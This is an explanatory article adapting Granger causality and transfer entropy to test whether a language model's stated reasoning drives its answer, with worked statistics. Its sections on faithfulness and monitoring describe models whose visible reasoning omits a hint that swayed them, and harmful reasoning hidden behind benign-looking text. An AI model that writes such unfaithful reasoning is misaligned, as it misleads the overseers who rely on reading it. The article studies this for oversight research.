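# Granger-Style Tests of Whether a Language Model's Stated Reasoning Drives Its Answer

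## What it would mean for stated reasoning to drive an answer

Granger-style tests of stated reasoning check whether the reasoning a language model writes before its answer helps predict that answer. They adapt Granger causality and transfer entropy, two statistical methods for testing whether the past of one series improves forecasts of another. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers, researchers and users read it to learn why the model answered as it did. This assumes that the reasoning drove the answer. "Drove" can mean different things, and a test of prediction is relevant to only some of them.

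### How a model produces reasoning and an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the probability as P(w_i | w_<i), where w_i is the next token and w_<i stands for all the tokens before it. Every token of the reasoning and the answer can therefore depend on the user's text and on everything the model has already produced.

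The prompt, X, is the text given to the model. The chain of thought, Z, is the reasoning the model writes before its final answer, Y. A rollout is one sampled run on a prompt, with one chain of thought and one answer. Because sampling is random, a second rollout on the same prompt may produce different reasoning and a different answer. For this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought is too little evidence for a causal claim, and they study the distribution of chains that a prompt can produce.

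In an invented example, a user asks which city lies further north, (A) Rome or (B) New York, and adds, "My colleague thinks it's B." The model writes that New York has long, snowy winters while Rome has a mild Mediterranean climate, so New York must lie further north. It answers B. Rome is actually about a degree further north, and the chain of thought never mentions the colleague. Experimenters have built many real questions of this kind. Macar and colleagues, for example, used the hint "A professor thinks the answer is (B)."

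### Three claims about the same transcript

In the weakest sense, saying that the passage about winters drove the answer means only that someone who has seen the chain of thought can guess the answer better than someone who has not. This is the predictive claim. It is plainly true in the example, but it would be just as true if the colleague's opinion alone had fixed the answer at B and the model's remarks about climate had no effect on it.

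The text claim is that the chain of thought, as a string of tokens, changes the answer, whatever those tokens mean to a reader. Under this claim, replacing the chain of thought with different text while keeping the prompt the same shifts the probabilities of A and B.

The reasons claim holds that the reasons a reader finds in the text are what changes the answer, so the model ends at B because of the point about winters. If so, a chain of thought with the climates reversed, making New York mild and Rome snowy, should push the model towards A. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check for "causal relevance". An assertion is irrelevant to the answer if someone can replace it with its negation and still get the same answer.

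The text claim can be true when the reasons claim is false. Suppose the chain of thought ends with "so the answer is B" and the model copies the letter. Changing that last line would change the answer, but changing what the text says about the weather would not. Barez and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5 and 12 cm. It miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the correct total of 30. Following the written steps would have given 33. The faulty calculation may still have helped the model produce what came next, so the text may well matter, but the model did not get its number from the stated step. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, grant that a model could in principle use its tokens with meanings quite different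 from the ordinary ones, though they think current models mostly use language much as people do, because they learned it from human text.

### Putting a number on prediction

Information theory gives the predictive claim an exact form. The entropy of the answer, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures its uncertainty in bits. An answer as unpredictable as a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. Mutual information, I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), is the average amount by which knowing the chain of thought, Z, reduces that uncertainty. Conditional mutual information, I(Z;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z), is the average reduction for someone who already knows the prompt, X.

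An example shows how the two can differ. Half of the prompts include the colleague's hint towards B, and the other half include the same hint towards A. The chain of thought supports the hinted city in three quarters of the rollouts and the other city in the rest. Two imaginary models differ only in the final step. The chain-following model always gives the answer that its chain of thought supports, while the hint-following model always gives the colleague's answer, whatever it has just written.

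| Quantity, in bits | Chain-following model | Hint-following model |
|---|---|---|
| H(Y), uncertainty about the answer | 1 | 1 |
| H(Y\|Z), once the chain of thought is known | 0 | 0.81 |
| I(Z;Y), mutual information | 1 | 0.19 |
| H(Y\|X), once the prompt is known | 0.81 | 0 |
| H(Y\|X,Z), once both are known | 0 | 0 |
| I(Z;Y\|X), conditional mutual information | 0.81 | 0 |

Both models answer B half the time, so the entropy at the top is 1 bit. With the chain-following model, the chain of thought determines the answer, so reading it removes the whole bit. An observer who has already read the prompt starts with less uncertainty, because the hinted answer comes up three times in four. The entropy is then −(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼), or about 0.81 bits, and the chain of thought removes all of it.

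The hint-following model's chain of thought has no effect on its answer, but the two agree in three quarters of the rollouts, so the text carries 0.19 bits of information about the answer. An observer who already knows the prompt learns nothing more about the answer from the text. Mutual information is also symmetric between the chain of thought and the answer, so it can't show which one drives the other.

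### The causal graph

Arrows must come from a causal model, which for this problem has arrows from X to Z, from X to Y, and from Z to Y. An arrow means that one variable directly causes another, making "some causal difference" to it (*Causal Models*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) by a route that passes through no other variable in the graph. The model writes its reasoning in response to the prompt, so there is an arrow from X to Z. There is also an arrow from X to Y, because the model can still draw on the prompt when it produces the answer, and the colleague's remark can therefore affect the answer directly. The arrow from Z to Y represents the text claim.

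A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. If the colleague's remark leads the model to write about winters rather than latitudes, and writing about winters then leads it to answer B, the chain of thought mediates the effect of the hint. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) gives the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so people who trained would find work more often than the rest even if the training were useless. The prompt confounds the chain of thought and the answer in the same way, and it accounts for all of the 0.19 bits in the hint-following model.

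*FACT-E* (2026), a method for judging the quality of chains of thought, adds the model's internal knowledge as a further cause. When all the rollouts come from one model, that knowledge cannot produce a correlation across them, because the weights that hold it are the same in every rollout. Pooling rollouts from several models makes it a possible confounder.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, which removes the graph's arrows into that variable and leaves every other mechanism alone. The notation do(Z=z) means that an experimenter has set the chain of thought to z regardless of what the prompt would have led the model to write, so the arrow from X to Z is removed. In the example, the hint-following model answers B in three quarters of the rollouts where its own chain of thought supports B. If an experimenter inserts a chain of thought for B into every rollout,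 the model answers B in only half of them, the same share as when the inserted chain of thought supports A. The chain-following model answers B in 100% of rollouts with a chain of thought for B, whether the model wrote it or the experimenter inserted it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) argues that transcripts alone cannot show whether a model uses its chain of thought, because observing a chain of thought is different from inserting one. If the chain of thought always supported the hinted city, the two imaginary models would produce identical transcripts, and no statistic computed from those transcripts could distinguish them. An experimenter could distinguish them by pairing a hint towards B with a chain of thought for A.

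How strong the arrow from Z to Y must be depends on the difficulty of the question. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Korbak and colleagues point out that the results of a later layer can reach an earlier one only through tokens the model has written. A long enough sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. A question such as which of two famous cities is farther north needs no such sequence, so a model can reach its answer without writing anything first, and the arrow may be weak or missing.

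### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Researchers agree on this general definition but differ on the specifics, so a chain of thought that counts as faithful in one study can count as unfaithful in another.

Barez and colleagues give the most demanding definition. The steps must be relevant, the conclusion must depend on them, and the text must disclose all the critical causes of the conclusion. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but they are not quite consistent about this. They say soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model may really have reasoned badly, and then list it among jointly necessary conditions. The training method *CASE* (2026) uses a purely structural definition, under which a model is faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the chain of thought, so the graph has no arrow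 from X to Y. Jia and colleagues require that the chain of thought leave little uncertainty about the answer (H(Y|Z) is low), that the prompt add almost nothing about the answer once the chain of thought is known (I(X;Y|Z) ≈ 0), and that the answer depend causally on the chain of thought. The benchmark *RFEval* (2026) requires that the reasoning and answer take a consistent stance. It also has a causal condition, that inserting a contrary argument changes the stance of either the later reasoning or the answer.

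Suppose again that the colleague's remark works entirely through the chain of thought, by steering the model towards winters. The reasoning is then faithful by *CASE*'s definition. It can also meet the condition that Jia and colleagues place on the prompt, since everything in the prompt that bears on the answer has affected the text. By the standard of Barez and colleagues it is unfaithful, because a reader would never learn that the colleague's remark influenced the answer. Such a case is plausible, because when Macar and colleagues moved reasoning written under a hint into a prompt without one, the hinted answer became more likely, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The reasons claim is therefore weaker than faithfulness in this demanding sense, since the point about winters may change the answer even if the text omits what led the model to raise it.

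### What monitoring requires

These distinctions matter most to people who oversee AI systems by reading their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious cases, so that someone can block the output, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to check another's actions and the reasoning text behind them. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They say that monitorability has so far relied partly on chain of thought, and they expect this kind of monitoring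 to become harder as models grow more capable.

For a simple alarm, the predictive claim may be enough. If talk of sabotage in the chain of thought reliably comes before sabotage, a monitor can stop the action even if no one knows what caused it. But the correlation comes from past rollouts and may not hold after further training or on an unfamiliar prompt. Correcting a model by editing its reasoning midway also requires the text claim to be true, since otherwise the edit will have no effect.

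Anyone who reads the reasoning to find out why a model did something needs the reasons claim to be true. Anyone who takes innocent-looking reasoning as a sign that all is well also needs the text to leave out nothing important. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a model doesn't need to reason in writing, harmful reasoning can take place in its internal activations while the visible text looks benign. Yet reliance on the stronger claims is common. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and in 21.7% of them the method or the safety argument depended on the text reflecting the model's actual computation. In the example, a developer who trusted the passage about winters would conclude that the model was bad at geography and train it on more maps, but the model would still agree with the user's colleagues.

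## Granger causality, transfer entropy and the chi-squared test

Decades before language models existed, economists had a way to test the predictive claim using time series, which are sequences of measurements at regular intervals. Y is the series an analyst wants to forecast, Z is the suspected cause and X is any third series, corresponding to the answer, the reasoning and the prompt respectively. Y_t is the value of Y at time t.

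### Granger's two regressions

In 1956 the mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed that one signal causes another if the first signal's past improves predictions of the second. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, quote his example of morning temperatures in Boston and in Albany, which lies to the west. Weather there generally moves from west to east, so Albany's past temperatures should improve a forecast for Boston.

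The economist Clive Granger gave the idea a testable form in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969). The test compares two regressions, which are formulas that predict a value as a weighted sum of other values. If each series has an average of zero, they are:

Reduced model: Y_t = a_1 Y_{t−1} + … + a_m Y_{t−m} + e_t

Full model: Y_t = a′_1 Y_{t−1} + … + a′_m Y_{t−m} + b_1 Z_{t−1} + … + b_m Z_{t−m} + e′_t

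The reduced model forecasts Boston from its own last m temperatures, and the full model adds Albany's. The analyst chooses each model's weights to minimize the variance of its error, e or e′. The models are nested, meaning the full model becomes the reduced one when every b is zero, so the full model can't fit the data worse. If Albany's past really lowers the error variance, Albany's series Z Granger-causes Boston's series Y. The analyst can then swap the series to test the other direction. Granger called influence in both directions feedback.

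Both models have to include Boston's own past. Boston tends to be warm today if it was warm yesterday, and when Boston is warm, Albany usually is too. An analyst who only correlated Albany's past with Boston's present would credit Albany with information that Boston's own record already contains.

Granger's general definition was much broader than the two regressions. Z causes Y if all past information in the universe predicts Y better than the same information without Z. He admitted that the universe was the "one completely unreal aspect" of the definition and replaced it with a set of series, D, that the analyst selects. He then considered only linear predictors and measured their success by error variance. From then on, he wrote, causality would mean "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D".

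Granger therefore defined causality in terms of predictability, relative to the available data. He assumed that the future cannot cause the past, but his definition does not cover what would happen if someone changed Z. He warned that an analyst who leaves out a third series that drives both Y and Z may find "spurious causality" between them. He also accepted some odd consequences. If the past of a series predicts it perfectly, nothing else can count as its cause, because there is no error left to reduce. If Z affects Y a day later but the analyst records both only every second day, the influence can look simultaneous.

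### Transfer entropy and directed information

Regression works on numbers, but the words of a text and the options in a multiple-choice question are categories. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, argued that definitions based on linear predictors are inadequate for discrete data and replaced them with one based on conditional independence. Under this definition, Z does not cause Y if Z's past adds no information about Y_t beyond what Y's past provides.

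The physicist Thomas Schreiber provided a measure of how far two series depart from that independence. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, named it transfer entropy:

T(Z→Y) = Σ p(y_t, y_past, z_past) log [ p(y_t | y_past, z_past) / p(y_t | y_past) ]

Here y_past and z_past stand for the last few values of each series, and the sum runs over every possible combination of values. The ratio compares the probability of the next value with and without knowledge of Z's past. The same quantity is a difference between two entropies:

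T(Z→Y) = H(Y_t | Y_past) − H(Y_t | Y_past, Z_past) = I(Z_past; Y_t | Y_past)

Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information, like I(Z;Y|X), but it conditions on the target's past instead of the prompt. Unlike plain mutual information, it generally changes when you swap the two series.

Schreiber wanted to replace a common workaround, calculating the mutual information between one series and a delayed copy of the other. That method can't distinguish information passed between two systems from information they share because of a common history. He demonstrated the difference on a simulated row of 100 units in which influence could travel in only one direction. At one coupling strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two units and every two time steps. The mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, because each unit's state revealed its neighbour's, but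 the transfer entropy was zero, because each unit's own past already determined its future.

A related measure came from communication theory. In 1990 James Massey was studying channels with feedback, in which what the receiver gets can influence what the sender transmits next. He defined the directed information from Z to Y over n time steps as

I(Zⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σ I(Z_1, …, Z_t; Y_t | Y_1, …, Y_{t−1}), summed from t = 1 to n

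Directed information is a sum over time, so it grows with the length of the record. Each term is the information that the source up to and including time t gives about Y_t, beyond what Y's history gives. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), a notebook by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, compares this definition with that of transfer entropy. Transfer entropy concerns a single time step and uses a fixed number of past lags, so it is constant for a process whose statistics are stable. It also excludes the source's present value, Z_t.

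Amblard and Michel show that if transfer entropy uses the whole past, directed information is the sum of the transfer entropies at each step plus a term for instantaneous exchange, I(Z_t; Y_t | all earlier values of both). The instantaneous term is the same in both directions, so it can't indicate which series drives the other. They also show that the mutual information between two whole series equals the directed information from Z to Y plus the information that Y's past gives about Z. If there is feedback from Y to Z, mutual information therefore overstates the influence of Z on Y.

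### The Gaussian case and its factor of two

For variables with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the regression test and the information measure give the same result. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance σ² is ½ ln(2πeσ²), so entropy depends only on variance. Subtracting the full model's entropy from the reduced model's makes the constants cancel:

Granger causality: F(Z→Y) = ln[ var(e) / var(e′) ]

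Transfer entropy: T(Z→Y) = ½ ln[ var(e) / var(e′) ]

Hence F = 2T, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. The factor of two appears only because the usual definition of Granger causality leaves out the ½ in the entropy formula. With natural logarithms, transfer entropy is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a forecast from Boston's own past has an error variance of 2, and adding Albany's past lowers it to 1.5. Granger causality is then ln(2/1.5), or about 0.288, and transfer entropy is 0.144 nats. Results about one measure carry over to the other, and *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses this to apply its account of suppression by correlation to both.

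Granger causality and transfer entropy can disagree when the variables are not Gaussian. Amblard and Michel give the example Y_{t+1} = αY_t + βZ_t² + noise, where Z_t varies symmetrically around zero. Z_t and −Z_t have the same effect on Y_{t+1}, so the correlation between Z_t and Y_{t+1} is zero. Adding Z to a linear regression therefore does not improve its prediction of Y, but the transfer entropy is positive. Barnett and colleagues note that nonzero Granger causality implies nonzero transfer entropy even without the Gaussian assumption.

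### From two likelihoods to a significance test

An estimate of transfer entropy from real data is almost never exactly zero, because the full model has extra parameters that can fit chance patterns. To judge an estimate, we need to know how large it would tend to be if Z added no information. Barnett and colleagues knew of no general answer in 2009, but Barnett and Bossomaier (2012) supplied one in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*.

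Suppose an analyst has n observations of each series and decides to look back k steps. The first k observations serve only as history, which leaves n−k usable transitions. The full model gives each observed y_t a probability based on the last k values of both series, and the reduced model bases it on the last k values of Y alone. A model's likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the transitions:

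L_full = Π p_full(y_t | y_past, z_past)

L_red = Π p_red(y_t | y_past)

The analyst chooses each model's parameters to maximize its likelihood. A likelihood requires a model of both series, but the analyst is interested only in how Y behaves. Barnett and Bossomaier therefore assume that each new value of Z is an independent random draw. This assumption is usually false, but it does not affect the ratio of the two likelihoods, because the factors for Z are the same in both and cancel.

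The estimate of transfer entropy is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, scaled by the number of transitions:

T̂ = (ln L_full − ln L_red) / (n−k)

In other words, it is the average amount by which Z's past raises the log probability of what Y did next.

The first part of their theorem is that this estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true transfer entropy as the record grows. Conditional entropy is by definition minus the expected log probability, so the average log probability of the observations under the true full model converges to −H(Y_t | Y_past, Z_past). No other set of probabilities can have a higher expected log probability (Gibbs' inequality), so the best-fitting parameters converge to the true ones. The average for the reduced model converges to −H(Y_t | Y_past), and the difference between the two limits is the transfer entropy.

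The second part says how the estimate varies from sample to sample. If the true transfer entropy is zero, then for large samples

2(n−k)T̂ follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom,

where d is the number of parameters in the full model minus the number in the reduced model. This is the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables. Loosely, each unnecessary parameter improves the fit by a random amount, and together these improvements add up to a chi-squared variable. Its average is d, so even when Z has no influence the estimate averages about d / (2(n−k)) instead of zero. If 2(n−k)T̂ is larger than 95% of the chi-squared distribution, the analyst rejects the hypothesis of zero transfer entropy at the 5% level.

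If the true value T is above zero, the statistic approximately follows a non-central chi-squared distribution with the same d and non-centrality parameter λ = 2(n−k)T. The normal variables in the sum no longer all have means of zero, and λ is the sum of their squared means. Because λ grows in proportion to the number of transitions, a longer record makes a real effect easier to detect.

When both series take a finite number of values, the analyst doesn't need to invent a model. Let Y have a possible values and Z have b. There are a^k b^k possible joint histories, and for each of them the analyst estimates a−1 probabilities, the last one being whatever is left over. The full model therefore has (a−1)a^k b^k parameters and the reduced model has (a−1)a^k. The difference is

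d = (a−1)a^k(b^k−1)

In this case the best-fitting probabilities are the observed frequencies, so an analyst can compute T̂ by counting how often each pattern occurs and putting the frequencies into Schreiber's formula.

### A chain of coin tosses

Barnett and Bossomaier illustrate the theorem with two series of zeros and ones. At each step, Y copies Z's previous value with probability θ and otherwise takes the result of a fair coin toss. Z copies Y's previous value with probability φ and otherwise takes the result of a separate toss. With a lag of one step, the transfer entropy from Z to Y is

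T = ½(1+θ) ln(1+θ) + ½(1−θ) ln(1−θ)

At θ = 0.4, Y agrees with Z's previous value 70% of the time, because it copies Z in 40% of cases and matches by chance in half of the other 60%. Y's own previous value doesn't help predict Y, so without Z the uncertainty about Y is that of a fair coin, ln 2 or 0.6931 nats. Knowing Z's previous value lowers it to −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.6109 nats. The transfer entropy is the difference, about 0.0823 nats.

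With a = b = 2 and k = 1, the full model has four parameters and the reduced model has two, so d = 2. The 5% threshold for a chi-squared variable with 2 degrees of freedom is 5.99. If an estimate from 100 usable transitions were 0.0823, the statistic would be 2 × 100 × 0.0823, or about 16.5, which is above the threshold. A value that high would occur about 0.03% of the time if θ were zero.

The same estimate from fewer transitions can be very weak evidence. The table gives the theorem's large-sample approximations for this chain, with transfer entropies in nats.

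| Usable transitions | Average estimate if θ = 0 | Estimate needed to pass the 5% threshold | Statistic if the estimate is 0.0823 | Chance of detecting θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 3.3 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 8.2 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 16.5 | 96% |

At 20 transitions, the average estimate for a chain with no influence from Z is more than half the true value at θ = 0.4. The test would fail to detect the real influence at θ = 0.4 about two-thirds of the time.

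To check the approximations, Barnett and Bossomaier simulated the chain 100,000 times at each of several lengths, with φ at 0.6. As the chain got longer, the estimates approached the predicted distributions at both θ = 0 and θ = 0.4, but faster at θ = 0. The percentages in the last column are therefore rougher than the thresholds, especially for short records.

The result also depends on how many lags the analyst uses. With φ at 0.6, Z's previous value is often a copy of Y's value from two steps ago. With one lag, the analyst credits Z with all the information in that value. Adding a second lag accounts for Y's earlier value directly, and the transfer entropy for the same mechanism at θ = 0.4 is then only about 0.053 nats. Part of Z's apparent contribution was Y's own history, fed back through Z. The paper suggests choosing the number of lags, k, with standard criteria that reward a better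 fit and penalise extra parameters.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires stationarity, meaning that the statistical behaviour of the series does not change over time. Without it, the series would have no single transfer entropy to estimate, and an analyst could not treat transitions from different times as repeated samples from the same distribution. Granger set nonstationary series aside for a similar reason, since a causal relation between them could exist at some times and not others.

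Ergodicity is a separate condition, which guarantees that averages over one long record converge to averages over all possible runs of the process. The consistency proof relies on it when replacing expected log probabilities with averages over time. The chain of coin tosses is ergodic as long as θ and φ are both below 1. If both equal 1, each series copies the other forever. Y then stays at zero if both series start at zero, and alternates if one starts at zero and the other at one. In either case Y's own past soon predicts it perfectly, so every long record gives an estimate of zero. Yet across random starting values, Y's last value doesn't help predict its next one, while Z's last value determines it, so the one-lag transfer entropy is a full bit.

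The full model must also be correct, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities of Y_t and that k lags capture everything in the past that matters. The proof needs this condition to equate the best achievable log probability with an entropy. If the model is wrong, the likelihood ratio may converge to something other than transfer entropy, as it does when an analyst fits a linear model to the squared influence in Amblard and Michel's example. For finite alphabets, the choice of k is the main risk, because a full table of frequencies can represent any pattern of dependence on the last k values. The proof also assumes that different parameter settings give different probabilities, so that the estimate has a unique true setting to approach.

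Flexible tables need a lot of data, and the chi-squared result holds only in the limit of a long record. With ten possible values in each series, d is 810 at one lag and 89,100 at two. Most histories in such a table would never occur in a record of ordinary length, and the theorem doesn't cover samples that small. Barnett and Bossomaier call this the "curse of dimensionality". Models with fewer parameters ease the problem, but the analyst then has to justify their form. Chains of thought fit all of these assumptions poorly. For example, a rollout usually has one final answer, not a long series of them.

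### Third series and hidden causes

If the analyst has recorded a third series that might drive both Y and Z, the remedy is conditional transfer entropy:

T(Z→Y|X) = H(Y_t | Y_past, X_past) − H(Y_t | Y_past, X_past, Z_past)

Both models now include X's past, so Z gets credit only for what it adds beyond that. The chi-squared theorem extends to this case.

To illustrate conditioning, suppose that Albany's temperature has no effect on Boston's and that both respond to air masses from further west. Let X_t be the warmth of the air mass that reaches Albany on day t and Boston a day later, so that Albany's temperature is Z_t = X_t + noise and Boston's is Y_t = X_{t−1} + noise. X_t and the two noise terms are independent Gaussian variables with a variance of 1, and each is independent from day to day. Boston's past temperatures then don't help predict its temperature today, so the error variance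 is 2. Albany's temperature yesterday is a noisy measurement of the air now over Boston, and using it lowers the error variance to 1.5. These are the same figures as before, so the transfer entropy is again 0.144 nats.

With 100 usable transitions and one extra parameter, an estimate of that size gives a statistic of about 28.8, against a 5% threshold of 3.84. Albany does help to predict Boston, but an intervention on Albany's temperature, do(Z=z), would not change Boston's weather. More data would only make the result more significant, because the statistic grows with the length of the record. If the analyst also measures the air masses and conditions on them, both models have an error variance of 1 and the transfer entropy falls to zero.

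Granger described a case of this form in 1969 and answered that the paradox disappears once the analyst adds the real cause to the data. Schreiber likewise recommended conditioning on a common driver if it is known, but in practice it may not be. In one of his examples, a sleeping patient with apnoea, heart rate gave more information about later breathing than breathing gave about later heart rate. He pointed out that both could instead be responding to a common external trigger, and no calculation on the two recordings could rule that out.

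Conditioning can also hide real influence. If Z affects Y only through X, Z helps predict Y when the analyst looks at Z and Y alone. Once X is in both models, as Amblard and Michel show, Z adds nothing, even though changing Z would still change Y. A conditional transfer entropy of zero is therefore consistent with X being either a confounder or a mediator, and the analyst needs a causal graph from another source to tell which. Conditioning is still useful for finding direct links. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) calculates that in tree-shaped networks, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning indicates many links that do not exist.

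Researchers who work with these measures have mostly been careful about the word "cause". *Information Flows?* (2015) criticises reading transfer entropy as a flow from one series to another. In *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy*, Shalizi's first impulse is to say that none of these measures is a compelling account of causality, since they seem to ignore confounding. He adds, though, that Maxim Raginsky's work connecting directed information to causal graphs has shaken his confidence in that view. Barnett and colleagues treat Granger causality as a useful statistic, but hold that only perturbing a system and observing the result can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure.

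## Turning reasoning traces into data for the test

The chi-squared theorem of Barnett and Bossomaier requires a long, stationary record, which a single rollout can't provide. A rollout may have only a few dozen reasoning steps, and the early ones tend to restate the question while the last few usually contain a conclusion. It also has only one answer, which comes at the end.

Researchers run ordinary Granger tests on writing when they have a long enough record. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) checks every series for stationarity, then uses a Granger test to test whether language models have had a lasting effect on how much writing varies in complexity. But nobody could fit even the reduced model to a rollout, because the answer has no past values.

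No study published by December 2026 appears to have run a classical Granger or transfer-entropy test from a chain of thought to the answer that follows it, so any design for one is still a proposal. The closest work addresses other questions. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, argues that next-token prediction is itself a form of Granger-causal inference, which is a theoretical claim about how models generate text in general. Mechanistic Validity's *Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, a web page on methods for analysing neural networks, describes how to estimate transfer entropy between the internal activations of a model's components, treating earlier layers as the past. It also recommends checking any link with an intervention.

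### Many rollouts in place of one long record

Neuroscientists face the same problem because brain recordings are often non-stationary. *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series* (Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues, 2014) points out that transfer entropy, by definition, requires many realizations of a process, but these need not come from one long recording. Analysts with only one recording pool observations over time. If they can repeat the experiment under the same conditions, they can instead estimate the probabilities at a given moment across the repetitions.

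Language models suit this approach better than brains do, because a brain may tire or learn between trials. An experimenter can run the same weights on the same prompt, with the same sampling settings, as often as the budget allows. The rollouts are then independent draws from one distribution, so the test doesn't need the stationarity and ergodicity assumptions that it needed for the long record. The sampling has to be random, because if the software always picks the most probable token, the rollouts will be almost identical and there will be almost no variation to predict.

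With a fixed prompt X and a chain of thought Z, the conditional transfer entropy is

T(Z→Y|X) = H(Y | Y_past, X) − H(Y | Y_past, X, Z)

The model gives no answer before the final one, so Y_past is empty and drops out. This leaves the predictive information, H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z) = I(Z;Y|X). Rollouts of a single prompt x give an estimate of I(Z;Y|X=x), and the average of I(Z;Y|X=x) over prompts is I(Z;Y|X).

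Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, reach the same quantity in a different way. They hold the prompt fixed and add up the information that earlier steps give about each later step, plus the information that all the steps together give about the answer (the predictive information). They use the total to separate dependence that the written logic explains from dependence that it doesn't, but they don't test whether the information differs from zero by more than chance.

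In the weather example, controlling for Boston's own past kept the test from overstating how much Albany's weather helps predict Boston's. The rollout design has no history of the answer to control for, only the prompt. So if the model settled on an answer in its second sentence and wrote the rest to fit, the rest would still count as predicting the answer. The design keeps the time order of Granger's test and its comparison of a reduced model with a full one. Statistically, it is an ordinary test of whether two categorical variables are independent, known as the G-test.

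### Two hundred rollouts of one prompt

In an invented example, the prompt asks whether 391 can be divided evenly by any whole number other than 1 and itself. (It can, since 391 = 17 × 23.) In some rollouts the model divides 391 by one prime number after another (method A). In others it tries a few quick rules, such as adding up the digits, and then judges (method B). The analyst runs the prompt 200 times and records the method and the answer for each run.

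| | Answered yes | Answered no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Method B | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| All rollouts | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The reduced model ignores the method and gives every rollout the same probability of a yes, 130/200 or 0.65. The full model uses 0.8 for method A and 0.5 for method B. Their log-likelihoods are:

ln L_red = 130 ln 0.65 + 70 ln 0.35 = −129.489

ln L_full = 80 ln 0.8 + 20 ln 0.2 + 50 ln 0.5 + 50 ln 0.5 = −119.355

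The difference is 10.134, and the test statistic is twice that, about 20.3. With no answer history, the formula for the degrees of freedom simplifies to (a−1)(b−1), where a is the number of possible answers and b is the number of possible descriptions of the chain of thought. Here that is 1, so the 5% threshold is 3.84. If method and answer were unrelated, a statistic of 20.3 or more would occur about 7 times in a million. Dividing 10.134 by the 200 rollouts gives the estimated information, about 0.051 nats.

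This is overwhelming evidence of a rather weak link. An observer's uncertainty about the answer starts at 0.647 nats, and learning the method removes only about 8% of it. Knowing the method doesn't make a yes-or-no guess more accurate. Someone who always guesses yes is right in 130 of the 200 rollouts. Someone who knows the method would guess yes for A and could guess either way for B, and would also expect to be right 130 times. Knowing the method does improve the observer's confidence estimates, which can now be 80% for A and 50% for B.

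The statistic is the estimated information multiplied by twice the number of rollouts, so significance depends on the sample size as well as the strength of the link. With the same percentages, 20 rollouts would give a statistic of 2.0, which fails the test, and 2,000 would give 203. Even a trivial link will pass if the sample is large enough. If method A led to a yes 51% of the time and method B 49%, 20,000 rollouts split evenly would give a statistic of 8.0, although the estimated information would be only about 0.0002 nats.

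A report should therefore give the estimate alongside the significance level, preferably with a margin of error. Because of sampling error, the true value for the 200 rollouts could be anywhere from roughly 0.01 to 0.10 nats. The information also depends on how often the model uses each method. If it used method A in 95% of rollouts, the information would fall to about 0.010 nats, even if the rates of yes stayed at 80% and 50%.

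### Why raw tokens break the test

The example works because the analyst has boiled each chain of thought down to one of two labels. The obvious alternative is to use the text itself, but this fails even for a single token. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the question has four possible answers, and the analyst wants to know whether the first token of the chain of thought predicts the answer. The number of degrees of freedom is

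(4−1) × (50,000−1) = 149,997

and the 5% threshold is about 150,900. Yet a choice among four answers has an entropy of at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so the statistic from 200 rollouts can never exceed about 555. The test could not reject independence however well the token predicted the answer. It would take more than 54,000 rollouts before rejection was even arithmetically possible.

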